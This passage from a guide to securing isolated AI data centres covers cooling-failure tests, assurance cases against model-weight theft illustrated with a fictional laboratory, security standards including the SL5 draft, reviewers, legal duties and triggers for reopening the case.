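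Next they disconnect the controller and its screens. Staff have to start the pumps from switches on the machines and read the temperature from a dial gauge with no network connection. This test often exposes small problems, such as a missing key or a gauge nobody has calibrated. It should include the night shift, because the person who knows the pumps best probably works during the day.

If a chiller fails at night, the water reaches its limit in ten and a half minutes. An on-call engineer who takes 25 minutes to arrive would be too late to keep the cluster running manually and could only restart the cooling afterwards. The director would have to keep a trained person on site at night or accept an automatic shutdown. Manual operation for three full days would take at least three people working eight-hour shifts.

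For the shutdown test, staff place the safety system's temperature sensor in a bath of water and heat it past the limit. This tests the sensor, wiring, safety controller and power switch together, whereas typing a false value into the software would test only some of these parts. The machines should save their work and switch off, and the pumps should keep running until they have removed the remaining heat. If saving takes three minutes, the machines have time to finish after a chiller failure but not after a pump failure. Staff therefore test the flow switch separately and accept that a shutdown it triggers will lose unsaved work.

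The last test is recovery from a ruined controller. Staff set up the spare, load the program from an offline copy and time how long it takes to restore normal cooling. The FBI warns that a backup may contain malicious logic, so before loading it, a control engineer compares the copy with a version that predates any suspected intrusion.

These tests provide good evidence that staff know what to do and that the equipment works, but they cannot show that the safety system fails no more than once in 1,000 times. To be 95 per cent confident of that, the laboratory would need about 3,000 shutdown tests in a row without a failure, or one every day for more than eight years. It therefore has to rely on the manufacturer's data for the failure rate. Those data cover worn parts and random faults, but not an intruder who has reached the safety controller.

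## Writing the assurance case and having it reviewed

The fictional laboratory now has a folder of surveys, test results and maintenance records. Each covers a single control, so none shows on its own whether the weights are safe. The assurance case has to connect them to the director's claim clearly enough that a reader who doubts the claim can find its weakest point.

### The parts of an assurance case

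Engineers wrote assurance cases for safety long before anyone wrote them for security. In 1988, explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Britain then required offshore operators to set out in writing, with evidence, how they controlled the risk of major accidents.

A security case starts with a claim precise enough to be falsifiable, and names the attacker it covers. Its assumptions are what the author relies on without proof. The argument explains why the claim follows if the assumptions hold, and evidence such as dated test records supports individual steps. Finally, the author records the remaining reasons the claim might be false, which specialists call defeaters.

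Authors usually divide a large case into branches, each with a narrower claim. When the main claim needs every branch, it fails if any one of them fails. Doubts also accumulate within a branch. If a branch relies on four independent assumptions, each with a 95 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is only about 81 per cent (0.95^4).

A case can have all these parts and still be worthless. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people responsible had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway and treated the case as paperwork. The owner of a network that everyone calls air-gapped could easily make the same mistake.

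### One branch and a reviewer's attack on it

The director's main claim covers 24 months, but the first draft of the branch on outbound links contains a stronger claim. As before, the laboratory's figures are invented.

| Part | First draft |
|---|---|
| Claim | Nobody can copy the weights within ten years |
| Attacker | A state group (OC4) that already controls the management server |
| Assumptions | The two outbound links are the only way out; hardware limits them to 100 bytes a second; all copies of the weights are on the cluster; a thief needs the whole file |
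| Argument | At most 32 gigabytes can leave in ten years, about 3 per cent of the file |
| Evidence | The boundary survey and the limiter's specification |
| Remaining doubt | None |

The reviewer begins with the stored copies of the weights. The laboratory keeps an offline copy for recovery, old checkpoints from training, and another copy on the separate machine that recomputes results. Someone could carry any of these out of the building in an afternoon, regardless of the limit on the links. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) describes checkpoints as portable copies of a model and recommends protecting the places that store them as highly privileged systems. The director drops the assumption and adds a branch for stored copies.

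Next, the reviewer asks how small a useful copy of the model could be. In the most extreme projection by Brown and colleagues, the model would compress to 12.5 gigabytes, which an attacker could send out in about four years. Preventing that for ten years would require a limit below 40 bytes a second, but the links need about 90. Sending the temperature readings every five minutes instead of every minute would reduce the traffic enough. The director decides the laboratory doesn't need ten years of protection, because the weights should lose most of their value in two, and returns to the main claim's 24 months and 10 gigabytes.

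The limiter's specification shows only what the manufacturer promised, so the reviewer asks for a test in which a program on the management server sends as much as it can for 24 hours. At 100 bytes a second, 8.6 megabytes should arrive, but 9.9 megabytes do. The limiter does not count the addressing information attached to each message, where an intruder could also hide data. At the measured rate, 7.2 gigabytes could leave in 24 months, so the smaller claim still holds, but by a smaller margin.

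Finally, the reviewer objects to the word "nobody", since RAND promises only that an SL4 system will probably stop most OC4 operations. The revised claim is that, for 24 months, an OC4 attacker who controls the management server is unlikely to send more than 10 gigabytes of the weights out through the two links.

| Assumption | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| No other connection sends data out | Dated survey, with connection tests from inside | A device that was silent during the survey |
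| The limiter works | A 24-hour test by someone who did not install it | A fault or replacement since the test |
| Less than 10 gigabytes is useless to a thief | Published compression experiments | Better compression |

Other branches have to cover stored copies, dishonest staff, radio signals and attackers who use the model's answers to imitate it. If the director left one out, the main claim could be false even if every remaining branch were sound.

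### What the main standards cover

Most owners start from an existing standard, often because a regulator or customer requires one. Compliance can serve as evidence in an assurance case, but only for what the standard covers.

NIST's SP 800-53 is a catalogue of more than 1,000 security and privacy controls for US federal systems. Many contain blanks for the system's owner to fill in. One requires the owner to test whether someone could smuggle data out, but lets the owner choose how often, so testing once every ten years could comply. SP 800-82, NIST's guide for industrial plants, adapts the catalogue to equipment that has to keep running safely, but it is guidance and does not lead to a certificate.

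IEC 62443 is an international series of standards for industrial control systems. Under it, the owner divides a plant into zones of equipment with similar security needs and identifies the "conduits" that connect them. The series defines security levels from 1 to 4, which are easy to confuse with RAND's. A supplier who advertises an "SL4" controller probably means the IEC level, which applies to industrial equipment and does not cover the theft of model weights.

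A US military system needs formal permission to operate. Assessors examine its controls, and a senior official then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. In September 2025 the Pentagon announced a new process with more automation and continuous monitoring. Cloud services that hold secret material must meet Impact Level 6 (IL6). The *SL5 Control Catalog* describes IL6 as four sets of requirements, with later sets overriding earlier ones where they conflict.

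| Standard | Made for | Who decides whether an owner meets it | What an AI laboratory would have to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| SP 800-53 | US federal systems | Assessors and a federal official | Tests of models for hidden behaviour |
| SP 800-82 | Plants | The owner | Protection of weights and training data |
| IEC 62443 | Industrial control systems | The owner or a certification body | Protection of weights and training data |
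| Military accreditation | Classified systems | A government official | Tests of models for hidden behaviour |
| SL5 draft | Leading AI developers | The developer's own security chief | Outside review and safety of the cooling plant |

All of these include controls on connections, but an assessor who works from the owner's list will probably examine only the connections on it. The fictional laboratory had declared two of its nine crossings. An auditor could have confirmed that both were properly documented and still missed the supplier's modem.

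The standards are also weak on deliberate sabotage of results. SP 800-53 includes checks for altered software or firmware, but comparing stored files would have missed fast16's changes to the simulation software. None of them requires an owner to recompute important results on a separate machine.

Researchers at the Foundation for American Innovation compared widely used standards, including SP 800-53 and the international standard ISO 27001, with the needs of a data centre that trains advanced models. They concluded that the standards work well in the settings they were written for but were not designed for AI training. Accelerators exchange so much data that the usual inspection devices cannot keep up. The controllers that manage servers also need much stronger protection, because an intruder who takes one over may be able to reach the whole cluster. The researchers recommend starting from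 SP 800-53's controls for high-impact systems and recording where AI equipment needs something different.

NIST plans a series of overlays for AI systems and their parts, including model weights. An overlay is a set of changes and additions to SP 800-53. NIST has renamed the project from "Securing AI Systems" to "Super Intelligence Systems".

*AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a separate NIST draft by Guo and Tomlinson (2026), covers the computers, storage and networks of an AI data centre but leaves the building, power, cooling, supply chain and staff to related work. Someone who followed only this draft would leave out several routes that state groups have used.

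### Where the SL5 draft comes from

The SL5 Task Force, which wrote the draft, began work in March 2025 as a project of a US nonprofit. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes about 50 participants from AI companies, chip suppliers, data centre operators and government. By the time the draft came out in March 2026, the technical group alone had 100 people. The contributors thanked in the draft include OpenAI's head of security and a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA, but they do not necessarily endorse everything in it.

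The draft is version 0.1 of an overlay on SP 800-53. It isn't a NIST standard, and no law requires anyone to follow it. NIST's agenda for a July workshop (NIST, 2026) lists the draft in the same session as a RAND standard for SL3 and a framework from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

The draft SL5 standard covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. Thiergart and colleagues intend the full standard to build on IL6, with a detailed comparison to follow. A laboratory that met every requirement in the draft would therefore still be well short of SL5.

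The latest revision seems to date from 4 June 2026, the date on a web copy of the draft by Thiergart and colleagues. That copy is still marked version 0.1 and appears to be a working copy, so an owner should confirm the date with the Task Force before citing it. It lists 43 controls, the same number as the March version, which suggests that the update changed details and did not extend the scope.

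Besides the doubts about vetting and poisoned data, Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether any encryption equipment can protect a long-distance link against a state. They also don't know whether suitable accelerators will be available in time, or how to screen foreign staff to an equivalent standard. Privacy laws in California and Illinois may restrict the monitoring they want.

The developer also decides which of its models are capable enough to need SL5 protection. An assurance case should state the threshold and who set it, because a developer could otherwise avoid the requirements by setting it too high.

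### The dispute over SL5

The main argument for starting now is that some protections take years to build. A chip maker has to design security features into an accelerator before manufacturing begins, and shielding is hard to add to a finished building. Thiergart and colleagues want AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. They are particularly concerned about companies close to automating AI research, whose models a rival state might want to steal or sabotage.

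Sella Nevo, who led RAND's work on the security levels, argues that companies will not do enough by themselves. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, he writes that a company bears only a fraction of the harm if a foreign state compromises its model, and loses ground to competitors if it alone pays for strong security. He wants the US government to fund research and eventually build SL5 data centres, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars.

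In her May 2025 talk *Security*, Thiergart estimated informally that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. Her estimate is old and she had no public data to support it, but it suggests how much work they had left.

Some security practitioners object that nobody could reliably protect a file in daily use for even two years if a leading state made stealing it a top priority. They are probably right that nobody should promise such protection, and the Task Force claims only that SL5 could plausibly work. Similarly, Thiergart thinks that no system could contain a superintelligent AI indefinitely, but that strong containment would buy time.

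Delaying theft can be worth paying for, because stolen weights lose value as the thief's own models improve. A state may also have to choose between targets if each operation takes years. The objection therefore refutes a claim that theft is impossible, but not a claim that theft would take longer than the weights stay valuable.

The same practitioners expect companies to reject the hardest requirements, adopt something weaker and call it equivalent. This worry is harder to answer because under the draft each company certifies itself.

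The other dispute is about how much security measures would hinder research. Thiergart herself considers US security clearances too slow for the AI industry and the usual separation of secret projects too damaging to productivity. She also points out that many leading engineers are not US citizens and that few would move to a remote data centre.

Inside a weight enclave, nobody may write and run code interactively. If testing and signing each change took four hours (an invented figure), a researcher who now tries ten small changes in an eight-hour day could try only two, one after the other. To limit this slowdown, the draft lets researchers run experimental code in confined environments outside the enclaves. Neither side has published a measurement of how much SL5 would slow a real laboratory.

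One way to reduce the burden of SL5 is to apply it only to finished models. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes doing this with strictly separated systems, data diodes and mathematically proven communication protocols. Nevo's first pilot sites would also run models but not train them from scratch. Researchers could then work much as they do now, but a state could still steal checkpoints or poison the data while a model was being trained elsewhere.

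IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* recommends introducing a standard in phases, beginning with current best practice. A phased approach is compatible with the Task Force's argument if developers order the slow items early. The case for starting now is strongest for buildings and chips, which nobody can add in six months. It is weaker for strict working rules, which a laboratory could rehearse and hold in reserve.

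A prototype might settle part of the dispute. MATS's *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a notice for a research training programme, describes a plan to build one with leading AI developers. If the Task Force timed ordinary research jobs on the prototype and on an open cluster, it could replace guesses about productivity with measurements.

### Who can review a secret system

A reviewer of an isolated system needs to see the boundary map, the limits on outgoing data and the unsolved problems, all of which would help an attacker. Owners therefore tend to show this information to as few people as possible, and the people they trust most are often those who built the system.

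An internal red team, staff who attack their own organisation to find weaknesses, already has the access it needs, but its members answer to managers who may not want bad news. In 2018 the US Government Accountability Office reported that testers had found serious weaknesses in nearly all the weapon systems they examined during development. In one case, two testers needed an hour to get into a system and a day to take full control of it. Officials responsible for several of the systems had believed their systems were secure and dismissed some of the test results as unrealistic.

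Government assessors know attack methods that no private company does. Nevo proposes that the NSA, the CIA and US Cyber Command attack important AI systems every quarter, using undisclosed software flaws, physical break-ins and insiders' passwords. Such exercises would be much closer to a real OC4 or OC5 operation than a commercial test is. But a spy agency might withhold some of its best methods to avoid revealing them, so the assurance case should record which methods the assessors used.

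Outside auditors are more independent of the owner's managers, though the owner usually pays them. A conventional security audit checks whether the controls a company describes exist and operate. This is useful, but much easier than showing that the controls would stop a state group. Guo and Tomlinson add that traditional audits give a snapshot, while AI data centres change constantly. They call for automatic logging wherever data is handled. On an isolated network, auditors can read these logs on computers that never leave the site.

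Under the SL5 draft, the developer's chief security officer or a site manager certifies the secure building. Thiergart and colleagues themselves ask whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. It probably doesn't on its own, since the officer or manager would be judging work they are responsible for.

The fictional laboratory would do well to use all three kinds of reviewer. The internal team would test the system every month. Government assessors would attack it once a year, if they agree to, and an outside auditor would check that the laboratory has fixed the problems either group found. The auditor would choose which records to examine and would report to the laboratory's board, not to the security chief.

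The full case stays on site. The laboratory can publish a short statement with the claim, the type of attacker it covers, the date, the reviewers' names, what they tested and how many serious findings remain open. A customer could not verify the claim from this statement, but could see who had checked it and how recently.

### Legal duties and developers' commitments

Under the EU's AI Act, providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. They can use a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to demonstrate compliance. Signatories must state which attackers they intend to stop, including insiders, outsiders not backed by a state, and any others they expect. The code lists red-teaming and outside security reviews among the possible measures. It doesn't require SL5 or any other RAND level, so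 two signatories can comply while preparing for very different attackers.

The fictional laboratory might have no duty under the Act, which exempts AI used only for military, defence or national-security purposes, and models built solely for scientific research. The Act's rules for general-purpose models apply mainly to those on the EU market, and a model that never leaves an isolated cluster may not count as being on the market. Energy and water companies have separate duties under the EU's NIS2 directive, including giving the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident.

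California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from theft or tampering by insiders and outsiders. The developer chooses how strong that protection should be. AI developers in Illinois should check separately whether that state's SB 315 applies to them, because states differ in which developers they cover and what they require. The assurance case should record the date of each legal check and the version of the law checked.

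AI developers' security commitments have often not covered state attackers. In 2025 Nevo reported that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and that OpenAI had committed to no concrete security measures for models with comparable risks. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections that year, but excluded sophisticated insiders and most state operations aimed specifically at the company from their scope. Companies revise these policies frequently, so a customer should read the current version and check which attackers it covers.

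### When to reopen the case

The case describes the system as it is on the day of the review, so each assumption should have a list of events that would put it in doubt and a named person who watches for them.

| Event | What to check again |
|---|---|
| A new crossing, even a temporary one | The boundary map and every branch that relies on it |
| A new supplier, or new owners of an existing one | Incoming hardware and software, remote access and escorts |
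| A newly published intrusion method | Whether the method would work here, and whether anyone has already used it |
| A more capable attacking model | The effort and skill the case assumes an attacker needs |
| A much better way to compress models | The amount of data the laboratory can afford to lose |
| A more valuable or dangerous model on the cluster | The choice of attacker and the acceptable loss |

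The Highland report, for example, should have prompted a new review of the assurance case for any isolated Linux server, even one without a similar chain of connections, because an intruder who got in another way could have used the same altered login software.

Faster attackers can undermine an assumption in the assurance case even if nothing changes at the laboratory. Guo and Tomlinson report that the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its first known use in an attack has fallen sharply since 2018. The fictional laboratory's fixes wait an average of 15 days for the next delivery. If attackers now need only two or three days, the director has to arrange urgent deliveries or show that an intruder could not reach the flawed software.

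The director turns "a more capable attacking model" into a test, because the phrase alone is too vague to act on. The red team builds a replica of the laboratory's boundary, with false names and different passwords, and gives each major new model the same amount of time to get through it. If a model gets further than any before it, the director reopens the assurance case. The replica has to differ from the real network because a commercial AI company could otherwise learn the layout from the team's queries.

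Some changes, such as staff gradually becoming careless about escorts, produce no event that anyone would notice. The director therefore sets the assurance case to expire after 12 months, even if nothing has triggered a review.

Reopening one branch does not require rewriting the rest. If the supplier of the cooling pumps changes, the reviewer checks the branches that mention that supplier but not the compression calculation. Until the review is finished, the laboratory should act as if the affected claim were false. If the claim concerns a new cable, staff unplug the cable. If the limiter is in doubt, they disconnect the backup link and read the cluster's temperatures on site.
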